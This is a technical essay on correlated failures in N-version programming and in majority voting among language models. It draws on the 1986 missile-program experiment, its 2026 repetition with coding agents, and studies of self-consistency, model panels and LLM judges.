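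| 0.8 | 0.625% | 0.4% | 0.56% |

In the third row, the vote is no better than a single version. In the last row it is worse, because most programmers get the hard inputs wrong and their versions outvote the correct ones. Adding more versions would make the vote fail on nearly all of those inputs. Eckhardt and Lee show that voting always helps on average if no input defeats more than half of the programmers.

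They had no measurements of θ, so they assumed a distribution that they thought plausible. In it, about 99% of inputs caused no failures, and no input caused failures in more than a tenth of the programmers' versions. A single version failed on 0.02% of inputs on average. Getting the vote's failure rate below one in a billion would have taken five versions if they failed independently, but it took seventeen under this distribution.

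The model describes averages over all the versions that people might write, so it does not predict how a particular pair will behave. It also cannot provide a safety figure for a new system, because estimating θ for even one input would take many separately written programs. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, conclude that developers must measure the reliability of the combined system rather than multiply the failure rates of its parts.

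### Deliberately different methods

Eckhardt and Lee assume that both versions come from the same pool of programs. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered what happens if the teams have to work in different ways, for example with different programming languages or testing methods. Lardner had advised human computers to vary their methods for much the same reason. Each method now has its own difficulty function, θ_A or θ_B, and the formula becomes

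P(both fail) = E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. This happens when the inputs that are hard for method A tend to be easy for method B, and the two versions then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

In the example above, suppose each method has θ = 0.5 on its own 1% of inputs. If both methods find the same inputs hard, the versions fail together on 0.25% of inputs, as before. If only a tenth of the hard inputs are the same, the figure falls to 0.025%, and if none are, the versions never fail together. The versions fail together less often than independent versions would only if the methods share fewer than one in a hundred of their hard inputs. This condition is demanding, but a pair that falls well short of it can still fail together much less often than two versions written by the same method.

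It is doubtful that real methods ever meet the condition. Littlewood and Miller found a positive covariance in data from the 1986 experiment. They found a negative covariance in another experiment, for which researchers had planted errors in programs, but Littlewood and colleagues later called that case "rather a contrived one". Using a different method can also make the combined system less reliable if that method produces worse programs. When three programs vote, it is mathematically possible for three different methods to do worse than one method used three times.

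Brilliant and colleagues thought that minor differences in the software development environment would do little to reduce correlated failures. If special cases in the geometry caused the failures, a second team would have needed a method in which those cases did not arise, and a new programming language would not provide one.

### Whether voting pays anyway

Les Hatton, a software researcher, argued that several versions of a program can be worth having even if their failures are correlated. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) took up this argument in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, where they repeated the 1986 experiment with AI systems as the programmers.

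The original data support Hatton. According to the reply by Knight and Leveson, a single version failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, and a vote of three failed on 0.004%. Voting cut the failure rate by a factor of about 17. If the versions had failed independently, the vote would have failed on only about 0.0001% of inputs, so the gain was much smaller than the theory predicted, but still large.

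Results varied widely around the averages. Some groups of three failed more often than some single versions, and no group could do better than the six versions that never failed. But nobody could have identified those six beforehand, since all 27 had passed their acceptance tests. Voting helped partly because it protected against choosing a bad version, such as number 22, which accounted for half of all the failures.

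Three versions cost roughly three times as much to write as one, so they should be compared with a single program on which the developers spend three times as much. No experiment has settled which is better. Improving one program gets steadily more expensive because the remaining faults rarely show. In some large IBM systems, a third of the faults that users had found would each appear only about once in 5,000 years of running. To be 99% confident that a program fails less than once in 10,000 uses, a developer has to see it work about 46,000 times in a row. Writing a second version can be cheaper than such testing. In one British project with professional programmers, switching to a second version when a check rejected the first one's output prevented about 70% of the failures.

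N-version programming was used mostly in safety-critical work because writing several versions of a program was expensive. Language models have since made extra versions cheap enough for people to try the method again, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out.

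## The Knight–Leveson experiment repeated with AI coding agents

Ron and colleagues published their repeat of the 1986 experiment in June 2026, using coding agents as the programmers. Each agent combined a language model with an agent system, the software that lets the model create files, run code and fix errors. The team used five agent systems (Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode) with 23 models between them, and asked for the missile program in Pascal, Python and Rust. They made one attempt at each of the 69 combinations.

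The agents received the original specification word for word, fifteen worked examples and the function for comparing numbers. Nobody suggested an algorithm. As in 1986, a program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted, and 48 did. Most of the 21 failures were obvious, since twelve agents never produced the required file and five programs crashed immediately. The other four programs gave wrong answers. Shape of Code notes that the agents got no chance to fix a program that failed.

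Ron and colleagues then ran the 48 programs on one million random inputs and, for each input, compared all 241 output values with those of their own reference program. An error in the reference program is unlikely to have distorted the results, because 27 of the 48 programs matched it on every input.

The agents' programs failed on 0.04% of inputs on average, compared with 0.07% for the students' programs. This is weak evidence that agents program better than people, because later experiments with human programmers also had much lower failure rates than the 1986 experiment, according to Shape of Code. The specification has also been public for decades, so it may have been in the models' training data.

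### One mistake in eighteen programs

Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs. If the failures had been independent, the expected number would have been 115.36, which puts the result 29.20 standard deviations away. The excess is even larger within each language:

| Language | Programs | Joint failures if independent | Joint failures observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 18 | 24.0 | 419 |
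| Rust | 17 | 4.9 | 419 |
| Pascal | 13 | 2.7 | 419 |
| All three | 48 | 115.4 | 429 |

(A recount by Shape of Code has slightly different figures, with 424 to 426 joint failures per language, and finds no significant difference between the languages.)

The three sets of 419 inputs all lie within the same set of 429, so any two share at least 409. Nearly all the joint failures therefore come from one set of inputs on which programs in every language failed.

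To see how much a change of language or agent system helped, Ron and colleagues calculated the correlation between the failures of each pair of programs. Twenty-one programs failed at least once, which gives 210 pairs:

| Pairs of faulty programs | Number | Failed on exactly the same inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Same language | 64 | 40 (63%) |
| Different languages | 146 | 81 (55%) |
| Same agent system | 52 | 34 (65%) |
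| Different agent systems | 158 | 87 (55%) |

Changing the language or agent system lowered the share of identical failures by only seven to ten percentage points. The study does not break down results by model, so the effect of changing the model is unknown.

The table rests on less evidence than its 210 pairs suggest. Among 21 programs, 121 identical pairs are possible only if 16 programs have the same failures (120 pairs) and two others match each other. The remaining totals in the study fit exactly if another two programs failed on the same 419 inputs as the 16, and on further inputs of their own. So 18 of the 48 programs seem to have shared one weakness. The figures for each language imply that it affected eight Rust, five Pascal and five Python programs. Codex was the only agent system whose admitted programs never failed.

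Many of the faulty programs made the same geometric error. Condition 9 of the specification is met if the list of radar points contains three points, a set number of places apart in the list, that do not fit inside a circle of a given radius. Condition 14 adds a further test of the same kind. These programs used the circle that passes through all three points, but when the points form an obtuse triangle, a smaller circle can contain them.

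For example, the points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 1) all fit in a circle of radius 2 centered on the midpoint of the longest side, but the circle through all three has a radius of 2.5. If the given radius is 2.2, a faulty program reports that the points do not fit.

Condition 2 applies the same test to three consecutive points, yet it caused far less trouble. Perhaps the same mistake was there but seldom mattered. The condition is met if any three consecutive points fail to fit, and a list of 100 points has 98 such sets, so misjudging one set rarely changes the answer. For conditions where the points must be far apart in the list, there may be only one set to test.

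People had made this mistake long before. ORA's *Verifying Launch Interceptor Routines With the Asymptotic Method* (1994) describes an attempt to prove that code written by Syracuse University students for the same specification was correct. Their code also used the circle through all three points, even for obtuse triangles. The models may have learned the mistake from human code, or it may be an easy mistake for anyone to make on this problem.

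Safety engineers discussed this question a few days before the results came out, in a mailing-list thread called *N-version programming moves the goal posts*. Thomas (2026) warned that several language models might share weaknesses, as programmers with similar training do. Jones (2026) thought that models trained mainly on text from different cultures, such as Chinese and American, might differ more than programmers do. Ron and colleagues included Alibaba's Qwen models, but their study doesn't give results for each model, so it can't test Jones's idea.

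### Ambiguity in the specification

Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, but their own analysis of the faults doesn't really support this. Condition 9 concerns points that "cannot be contained within or on a circle" of the given radius, which is hard to read as meaning the circle through all three points. The 419 inputs exposed a difficulty in the geometry, and clearer wording would have helped only by warning of it.

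The specification does have a real ambiguity in conditions 3 and 10, which test whether the angle at the middle of three points differs from 180 degrees by more than a set amount. The angle can be measured clockwise or counterclockwise, and according to the glossary "either can be used in this problem". The choice makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but it can here because the programs had to compare numbers to six significant digits, which include one more decimal place for a number near 0.1 than for a number near 6.

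Suppose the set amount is 3 radians and the angle is 0.141591 radians. The angle is below the lower limit of π − 3, or 0.141593, so the condition is met. Measured the other way round, the angle is 6.141594 and the upper limit is π + 3, or 6.141593. To six digits both are 6.14159, so the program treats them as equal and the condition is not met.

Programs that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote differed from the reference in this way. They are probably the two programs outside the group of 16 that matched each other. The totals imply that these two failed together on ten inputs, so ambiguity would account for only ten of the 429 joint failures. Knight and Leveson had concluded that ambiguity caused none of the shared faults in their experiment.

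It is debatable whether the angle programs were faulty. ORA criticized the 1986 experiment on the grounds that two correct programs can disagree on borderline numbers. It proposed running the reference program several times for each comparison, with slightly altered numbers, and passing any program that matched one of the results. This would probably clear the angle programs but few of the circle failures, since a radius of 2.5 is not close to 2.

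Ambiguity often makes programs disagree, which is useful to anyone who compares them. In *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) rewrote 1,304 programming tasks so that each had more than one plausible reading. One task asks for a function that removes "duplicate occurrences" from a list. Given 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, some programs would return 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and others 1, 3, 5. On one set of tasks, with programs from several models, the share of program pairs with different test results rose from 51% to 57%. On another set, with every program from GPT-4, the share doubled from 14% to 28%. The models were fairly old, released between 2023 and early 2025.

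Comparison fails when every program follows the same wrong interpretation of the specification. *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) describes a model that solved a card problem correctly when the text stated that the stack always had at least one card. Without that sentence, the model wrote a faulty program and did not ask about the missing detail. If other models filled the gap in the same way, their programs would agree. Jones expects mistakes in turning a specification into code to matter much less as models improve. Most remaining errors would then be in the specification itself, and a second program written from the same text is unlikely to catch them.

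### What the vote added

Ron and colleagues calculated how often a majority vote would have failed on the million inputs for each of the 17,296 possible groups of three from the 48 programs. Mean failures fell from 387.44 for a single program to 130.99 for a group, and 11,844 groups never failed. They call this the strongest evidence to date that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

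Most of the 11,844 failure-free groups contain at least two of the 27 programs that never failed. The vote in such a group is always right, whatever the third program does. There are 2,925 groups with three of these programs and 351 × 21 = 7,371 with exactly two, which makes 10,296 groups, or 87% of the failure-free ones.

The other 7,000 groups were the only real test of voting, because each had at least two faulty members. Voting removed every failure in 1,548 of them (22%), where the faulty members failed on different inputs. An example is a group with one program that had the circle mistake, one that had the angle problem and one that never failed.

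The fall in the mean is partly due to one program. The worst program failed 10,469 times, which contributes 218 to the average of 387.44. Almost no other program shared its failures, so the other two programs in a group could outvote it. Voting helped much less with the circle mistake. About 37.5% of single programs had it, and 31% of groups had it in at least two members. If all the failures had been independent, the average group would have failed on fewer than one of the million inputs.

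As in 1986, no group could do better than the programs that never failed, and the acceptance tests had not identified those programs. A program picked at random had a 56% chance of never failing, while a random group of three had a 68% chance but required three times as much programming and computing.

The money might be better spent on more testing. A program with the circle mistake fails about once in 2,400 inputs, so 11,000 random tests would expose it with 99% probability. The tester needs to know the right answers, and here a vote of all 48 programs would have given the right answer every time, because the 27 reliable programs were a majority. A developer could have used that vote to test the programs and then put a single good one into service.

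The same data show how strongly agreement between two programs indicates that they are correct. In 351 of the 1,128 possible pairs, both programs were right on all million inputs. In another 121 pairs, both failed on exactly the same inputs, presumably with the same wrong outputs, since they had made the same mistake. So 472 pairs would have agreed on every input, but in about a quarter of them both programs were faulty. Perfect agreement therefore raised the chance that a program was free of failures only from 56% to 74%, whereas it would have been close to proof if the programs had failed independently.

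### Twelve models on 224 problems

One specification can't show how common such shared mistakes are. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, July 2026) reported results for 224 programming contest problems. Twelve models wrote programs in Python, C++, Java, C and Rust. The prompts came in three styles: a plain request, a request for step-by-step reasoning, and a request for an unconventional solution. Each combination was attempted five times, giving 900 programs per problem and about 200,000 in total.

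The team left out problems that had been too easy or too hard for earlier models, so the failure rates are a poor guide to programming in general. They also discarded the 41% of programs that failed at least one of three basic tests. They ran the rest on ten ordinary tests per problem and about twenty more on edge cases, such as the largest input allowed.

Their measure of overlap compares two programs at a time. If one program fails F₁ of T tests and the other fails F₂, independence predicts F₁F₂ ÷ T joint failures. With O joint failures observed, the score is

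Z = (O − F₁F₂/T) ÷ √(F₁F₂(T − F₁)(T − F₂) ÷ (T²(T − 1)))

Suppose that two programs each fail three of ten tests. If their failures are independent, the expected number of joint failures is 0.9. The square root in the denominator of Z is 0.7. If the programs fail the same three tests, Z is (3 − 0.9) ÷ 0.7 = 3. If they share one failure, Z is (1 − 0.9) ÷ 0.7 = 0.14.

The average Z was 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases. Part of that rise comes from the formula, because Z equals the correlation multiplied by √(T − 1), and there were more edge-case tests. Converted to correlations, the averages are about 0.68 and 0.77. The average correlation among Ron and colleagues' 21 faulty programs works out to a little over 0.6, which is surprisingly close given how different the tasks were.

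Nogueira and colleagues also simulated votes. Reliability, the chance of passing every test for a problem, rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. (These figures may cover only the ordinary tests, since about 68% of the retained programs passed all the tests.) They then divided the gain by the gain that independent failures would have given:

| How the group was formed | Three programs | Five programs |
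|---|---|---|
| All groups | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Different languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same prompting style | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Different prompting styles | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Mixing models helped most, and changing the prompt did almost nothing. The gain also depended on which models were mixed. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash were the pair with the least overlap, with a Z of 0.80, and groups of five drawn from the two achieved 0.69 of the possible gain. But a model that overlaps little with another can still write worse code. Even the most reliable pair, GPT-OSS and GPT-4.1 mini, scored 0.97 in a vote, below the 0.98 that GPT-OSS scored without one.

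Both studies therefore reject the assumption that programs fail independently, and both find that voting does better than the average program but does not beat the best one. Nogueira and colleagues found a clear benefit from mixing models, whereas Ron and colleagues found only a slight one from mixing agent systems. The larger study, by Nogueira and colleagues, is the better guide on this question, because the comparison in the smaller one depends almost entirely on which programs happened to contain the circle mistake. But the results could also differ because Ron and colleagues used stronger models, which could run and correct their code.

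The contest problems had precise specifications, each with a single correct behaviour, so ambiguity can't explain why the programs failed together. Nogueira and colleagues regard such tasks as a best case for independence and expect messier real software to do no better. That doesn't quite follow, because Yang and colleagues found that vague requirements also make programs differ more.

To find the causes, the team read roughly 650 faulty programs for fifteen of the problems. In one problem, many programs counted through a huge range step by step instead of using a short formula, and ran out of time on the same large inputs. Four models wrote 209 of the 254 programs with this fault, and the strongest models wrote none of them.

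In another problem, programs had to decide whether values on a grid were connected. The 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same flaw of relying on totals such as the grid's dimensions without checking where the values lay. Because the shared flaw made programs fail on different inputs, a vote could sometimes correct the errors. Brilliant and colleagues had found the reverse, with unrelated mistakes making programs fail on the same inputs.

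## Putting the same question to several language models

Asking a language model the same question ten times takes much less work than writing ten programs, so developers often choose an answer by vote. They can ask one model many times and take its most common answer, which researchers call self-consistency, or ask several models and take the answer that most of them give.

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can reason differently and make different mistakes each time it answers a question. Repeated sampling averages out these mistakes, but not those the model makes on most attempts. Polling different models can also remove mistakes that only one of them makes.

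### Sampling one model many times

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an early result for Google's PaLM-540B model. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model scored 56.5% with one attempt per problem and 74.4% with a vote among forty attempts.

The right answer can win a vote among a model's repeated attempts even if the model is usually wrong. Suppose that a model gets a problem right 30% of the time and otherwise gives one of seven wrong answers, each 10% of the time. Over many attempts, the right answer will get the most votes. But if the model gives one wrong answer 40% of the time and various others 30% of the time, voting lowers accuracy from 30% for a single attempt to about 17% for a vote of 64 attempts and about 0.3% for a vote of 512.

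Contest mathematics suits voting because random slips seldom lead to the same wrong number. In *Deep Think with Confidence*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared single attempts with votes among 512 attempts for GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download. Voting raised its score from 91.8% to 97.0% on the 2025 AIME, an American school contest, and from 78.9% to 92.9% on a Harvard–MIT contest. The extra attempts require much more computation. Raising the score of a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, from 68% to 82% on the AIME took 511 more attempts per question and 100 million more tokens (words or parts of words).

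Voting helps less on hard science questions. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) tested two small models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level questions with four options each. Voting over 64 answers from Qwen2.5-7B lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions, but large gains on a few others raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9%.

The losses are less alarming than they sound, because when a model's most common answer is wrong, voting only removes the occasional correct answer that a single attempt would get by luck. Voting is still the better choice for anyone who only wants the best average score. But treating a large majority as a sign of confidence is dangerous. Even on the questions where Qwen2.5-7B's answers agreed most, the majority answer was right only 52.5% of the time. For the other model, Llama-3-8B, it was right 28.6% of the time,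 less often than on the questions where that model's answers agreed least.

Many newer models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, studied the effect with Qwen3 models, whose reasoning the user can switch on or off while everything else stays the same. The main measure is the chance that two of a model's wrong answers to a problem match. If five of eight attempts are wrong, three with one answer and two with another, it is

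(3×2 + 2×1) ÷ (5×4) = 0.4

Reasoning raised this chance in all ten comparisons. For the smaller Qwen3 model on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51. Wrong answers therefore became harder to outvote. But reasoning also cut the share of problems on which fewer than half of the attempts were right, from 37% to 14%, and the two effects roughly cancelled. On MATH-500, a vote of eight removed about a quarter of the errors whether or not the models reasoned.

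Weighting attempts by the model's apparent confidence has had mixed results. Fu and colleagues used one of their confidence measures to keep only the top tenth of GPT-OSS-120B's attempts. Its AIME score rose to 99.9%, but its score on the Harvard–MIT contest fell from 92.9% to 88.9%. Althoubi tried seven weighting methods on eight models and five tests, with eight attempts per problem, and none reliably beat a plain vote.

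No method of counting votes can select an answer that the model never gave. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) had each of three models attempt 150 contest problems sixteen times. The majority vote was correct 78.4% of the time, and at least one of the sixteen attempts was correct 87.7% of the time. When the vote was wrong, the attempts included the correct answer in only 43% of cases.

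Ma and Zhang then collected eight more answers and replaced the vote's answer if at least six of them agreed on a different one. This changed very little when the new answers came from more attempts of the same kind. When they instead had the model write programs and ran them to get the answers, the replacements corrected 2.6 errors per 100 problems and introduced none. That is only about four problems per model, and the study did not separate the effect of running the programs from other possible causes. Still, the result fits Lardner's advice that a second computation should use a different method.

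### When a model agrees with itself

Some systems accept an answer without review if nearly all of a model's attempts give it. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, audited this practice using 265,000 answers that 53 people on a graduate course had collected, fifty per question, from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions of it. On GPQA Diamond, the majority answer was right this often:

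| Model | All questions | Questions where at least 80% of attempts agreed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 40% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 64% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step | 58% | 72% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 52% |

Strong agreement was associated with correct answers in every row, but it was of little use for GPT-4.1. That model's repeated answers reached the 80% agreement threshold in 77% of cases, so the threshold screened out very little, and 48% of the answers that passed were wrong.

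Ding found a similar pattern in a smaller test of Anthropic's models. With strong agreement, the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 63% to 80%. The accuracy of Claude Opus 4.7, which agreed with itself more often, rose only from 58% to 64%.

Some of the agreement came from the position of the answer options rather than their scientific content. When Ding shuffled the options for 48 questions, the accuracy of GPT-4.1 mini fell from 50% to 29%. Both GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 chose option D too rarely, regardless of its content. Voting does not remove this kind of bias because it recurs on every attempt.

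The audit has weaknesses. Its participants wrote their own prompts and did not record which release of each model they used, although a rerun with known releases gave the same pattern. The answer key may also be wrong for a few questions. The GPT-4.1 models are not trained to reason at length, so the exact percentages may not hold for current models.

Agreement was more useful for saving money. In a simulation, stopping as soon as there was a consensus reduced the number of attempts by 60% without changing the error rate.

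### Different models with the same wrong answer

Ding also compared GPT-4.1 with the Claude models on 46 questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 questions and chose the same wrong option on ten of those. Given each model's habits in choosing options, about five matches would be expected by chance.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured the same thing on a far larger scale, with the published results of two public rankings of models:

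| Ranking | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

In a third test, twenty models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions across 1,800 pairings. The researchers labelled 450 pairings by hand and examined how each model's ratings differed from their own. For a typical pair of models from different companies, these differences had a correlation of about 0.65.

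The chance figures in the table assume that all the wrong options are equally likely to be chosen. They rarely are, so some of the agreement above chance comes from the questions rather than from similarities between the models. Whatever the cause, a vote fails when too many models choose the same wrong option.

A shared developer raised the rate of matching errors by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 points on Helm. A shared architecture, which was known only for the Hugging Face models, raised it by 7.6 points. The errors of more accurate models also matched more often. On Helm, the errors of two models each one standard deviation above average in accuracy matched about 13.5 points more often than those of two average models, which is six times the effect of a shared developer. On Hugging Face, the difference was about 5 points.

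Faulty answer keys might explain part of this. If the key to a question is wrong, accurate models will tend to choose the true answer, and the scoring will count this as a shared mistake. But if the effect is mostly real, the most accurate models, which are the most attractive choices for a panel, also add the least to each other.

On Helm, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two. Babbage inferred from six shared errors that the makers of the Chinese logarithms had copied Vlacq, and the case for a common source seems at least as strong for these two models.

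Choosing models from different families helps, but perhaps not much. When Gorbett and colleagues judged claims with classifiers that read the models' internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with a second type of classifier that share rose slightly.

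### Fifteen models on Colombian law

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, October 2026) reports a good test of polling. Fifteen models answered 305 four-option multiple-choice questions without internet access. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5% correctly, and the worst 57.7%.

On questions that some models got wrong, those models chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all fifteen scored 84.3%.

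With independent errors, it would have done much better. The Condorcet jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result, states that if voters err independently and each is right more than half of the time, a majority of them becomes almost certain to be right as their number grows. For M voters who are each right with probability p, where M is odd, the chance is

P(majority right) = Σ M! ÷ (k!(M − k)!) × pᵏ(1 − p)ᴹ⁻ᵏ, for k from (M + 1)/2 to M

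The fifteen models had different accuracies, so the calculation has to use each model's own figure. If their errors were independent, the chance that at least eight were right would be about 98%. The vote would then have been wrong on about five questions, but it was wrong on about 48.

The questions that the models all got right or all got wrong show the same dependence. Independent models with these accuracies would all have been right on about three of the 305 questions, and would almost certainly never have all been wrong. In fact they were all right on 95 and all wrong on five. Much of this is because some questions are harder than others, an effect that Eckhardt and Lee described for inputs to programs. Several of the hardest questions were also unfair. One of the five that every model missed depended on a document that the models did not have.

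In the study by Manrique and colleagues, the majority vote beat eleven of the fifteen models and scored almost ten points above the models' average of 74.6%. They conclude that majority voting does not help, which is true for someone who already knows which model is best. But the vote would have protected someone who had to choose a model without a test. Votes among programs gave the same kind of protection.

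At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Fifteen models guessing at random among four options would include at least one right answer 98.7% of the time, so the figure is very little evidence of what the models know. The study, however, interprets it as evidence that the models' collective knowledge includes the answer and that voting fails to extract it.

### The limit on choosing among answers

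If every model is wrong on a question, any method that picks one of their answers will be wrong too. Let β be the share of questions on which this happens. No vote can then be right on more than 1 − β of the questions, and neither can a router, which is a program that sends each question to the model it expects to do best. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, points out that the most such a method can gain over the best single model is

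(1 − β) − (accuracy of the best model)

Chen measured this limit on pools drawn from 67 models and 21 providers:

| Test | Models | Questions | Best model | All models wrong | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 67 | 330 | 83.6% | 5.2% | 94.8% |
| Programming contests | 18 | 63 | 82.5% | 7.9% | 92.1% |
| GPQA Diamond, multiple choice | 52 | 130 | 84.6% | 0% | 100% |

The perfect limit in the last row is due in large part to guessing. When Chen removed the options from 79 of the GPQA questions and had the models write their own answers, there were ten questions (12.7%) that no model got right, compared with none when the options were given. Users mostly ask questions without a list of options, so multiple-choice tests may overstate what combining models can do.

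Developers usually judge a mix of models by how strongly their errors correlate in pairs. Chen proves that these correlations can't reveal the limit, as a small example shows. Suppose that three models, A, B and C, answer four yes-or-no questions, and consider two possible patterns of errors:

| Question | Wrong in the first pattern | Wrong in the second pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | nobody | A, B and C |
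| 2 | A and B | A |
| 3 | A and C | B |
| 4 | B and C | C |

In both patterns, each model is wrong on two questions and each pair is wrong together on one, so the pairwise correlations are identical (all zero). In the first, at least one model is right on every question, so the limit is 100%, yet the vote is wrong on three of the four questions. In the second, the limit is only 75%, but the vote reaches it. A high limit therefore means only that at least one model usually has the right answer, while a vote needs most of the models to have it.

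Real pools of language models behave somewhat like the second pattern. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that all 67 language models would fail together on about 2% of the mathematics questions, less than half the observed rate. The observed rate is based on only 17 questions, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

Actual methods fell well short of the limit. Chen formed all 455 groups of three from fifteen leading and cheaper models. On average, the vote scored 10 percentage points below the group's best member on a hard test and 2 points below it on an easier one. On the easier test, a router trained on past questions gained less than one of about four possible points over the best single model, and that gain could have been due to chance. Three routers with more sophisticated designs gained nothing or did worse. One of them, GPT-5 mini with a summary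 of each model's strengths, sent every question to the best model.

The limit does not apply to a method that can produce an answer none of the models gave. The programs in Ma and Zhang's experiment could do this, and so could a system that looks up the relevant statute before answering a legal question.

### When polling does pay

Chen's groups did badly mainly because weak models outvoted strong ones. Voting has worked better among models of similar quality. Chen took six models with accuracies between 74% and 86.5% and compared answers from three of them with three attempts by the best one. The mixed group scored an average of 2.7 percentage points higher and was ahead in all 60 random splits of the data. Errors in the mixed group had a correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.80 for repeated attempts by the same model.

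*Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) describes three classifiers that identify members of the public in recordings of city council meetings. Their accuracies were 84.7%, 86.7% and 85.2%. A vote of the three scored 87.7%, one point above the best single classifier. If their errors had been independent, the vote would have scored about 94.3%, a gain of between seven and eight points.

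Deliberately choosing models that fail differently helps a little more. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares 200 highly varied groups of models with other groups of similar ability. The varied groups gave fewer wrong majority answers on all ten tests, usually by about one per 100 questions or less. The largest reduction, 4.3 per 100, was on the very hard Humanity's Last Exam, where the varied groups also gave 1.2 fewer right answers per 100 and left 5.5 more questions per 100 without a majority. Variety mostly turned wrong answers into no answer, which is a good trade if a person can then look at the question.

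In tests on medical and bioengineering questions, groups of models gained little over the best single model. In *From Small to Large* (2026), a vote of twelve models on medical questions scored 88.0%, against 88.3% for the best of them, and cost 10.2 times as much. The best possible group, with four models, scored 89.4% at 3.1 times the cost. In *BioEVAL* (2026), the best group of five scored 92.5% on bioengineering questions, against 90.0% for the best single model. Both best groups were chosen after their scores on the same questions were known, so a group chosen in advance would probably gain less.

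Ma and Zhang's results suggest comparing a panel with its best member, not just its average one, before paying for it. When they used a stronger model to correct a weaker one's vote, the weaker model's score improved, but the pair never clearly beat the stronger model alone, even when the stronger model had only eight attempts.

### Sending disagreements to people

Disagreement between models is most useful for choosing which outputs people should check. *ReviewMap* (2026) had a panel of models label comments from peer reviews and compared the panel's labels with those from five people. The two sets of labels differed on 47 comments. The panel was not unanimous on 69 comments, including 30 of those 47. Someone who checked only those 69 would have found 64% of the mismatches. The 69 were 15% of the total, if the panel labelled the same 470 comments as the people. This check would have missed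 the other 17 mismatches, because the panel was unanimous on them.

*LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites* (2026) recommends putting cases where two models disagree into a queue for specialists. Agreement is not enough to close a case, since both models may have missed the same source or learned the same outdated rule.

Doctors in Ontario tried an arrangement much like Maskelyne's, with two models in place of the human computers. Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026), in *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro separately extract 48 facts from each of eight papers on knee surgery, 384 in all. To produce the reference answers, two medical students also extracted the facts separately and settled their differences, and a surgical resident checked the result.

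Not counting answers that were only partly right, GPT-5.2 was wrong on 25 facts, Gemini was wrong on 21, and both were wrong on 15. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on one or two. The study presents the two models as complementary, and its abstract reports that at least one was fully right on 95% of the facts, but the figures in its results table add up to 88%.

On 24 facts, one model was fully right and the other was not, so someone comparing their answers could have found the right one by going back to the paper. But on about 27 facts, about 8% of those on which the models were counted as agreeing, both gave the same incomplete answer, which a comparison would not have caught. The two extractions together cost $3.22 and took about an hour of computing, which leaves plenty of money and time for someone to check a sample of the matching answers.

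## Using one language model to check another

Developers often show one language model a question and another model's answer, and ask whether the answer is right. They call the checking model a judge, and use judges to grade tests, filter training data and monitor systems in use. Unlike a second computer repeating a calculation independently, a judge sees the answer first and returns only a verdict.

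When two of Maskelyne's human computers both got an entry wrong, their figures often differed, so the comparer could still see that there was an error. When a language model judges another model's answer and wrongly accepts it, there is no second answer to compare, and the mistake looks the same as a correct acceptance. A wrong rejection does less harm, because somebody can look at the answer again.

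Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, and a judge accepts 54 of the right answers and 12 of the 40 wrong ones. Then 54 of the 66 accepted answers are right, or 82%. If the judge accepts 24 of the wrong answers instead, the figure drops to 69%, even though the judge still accepts 54 of the right ones.

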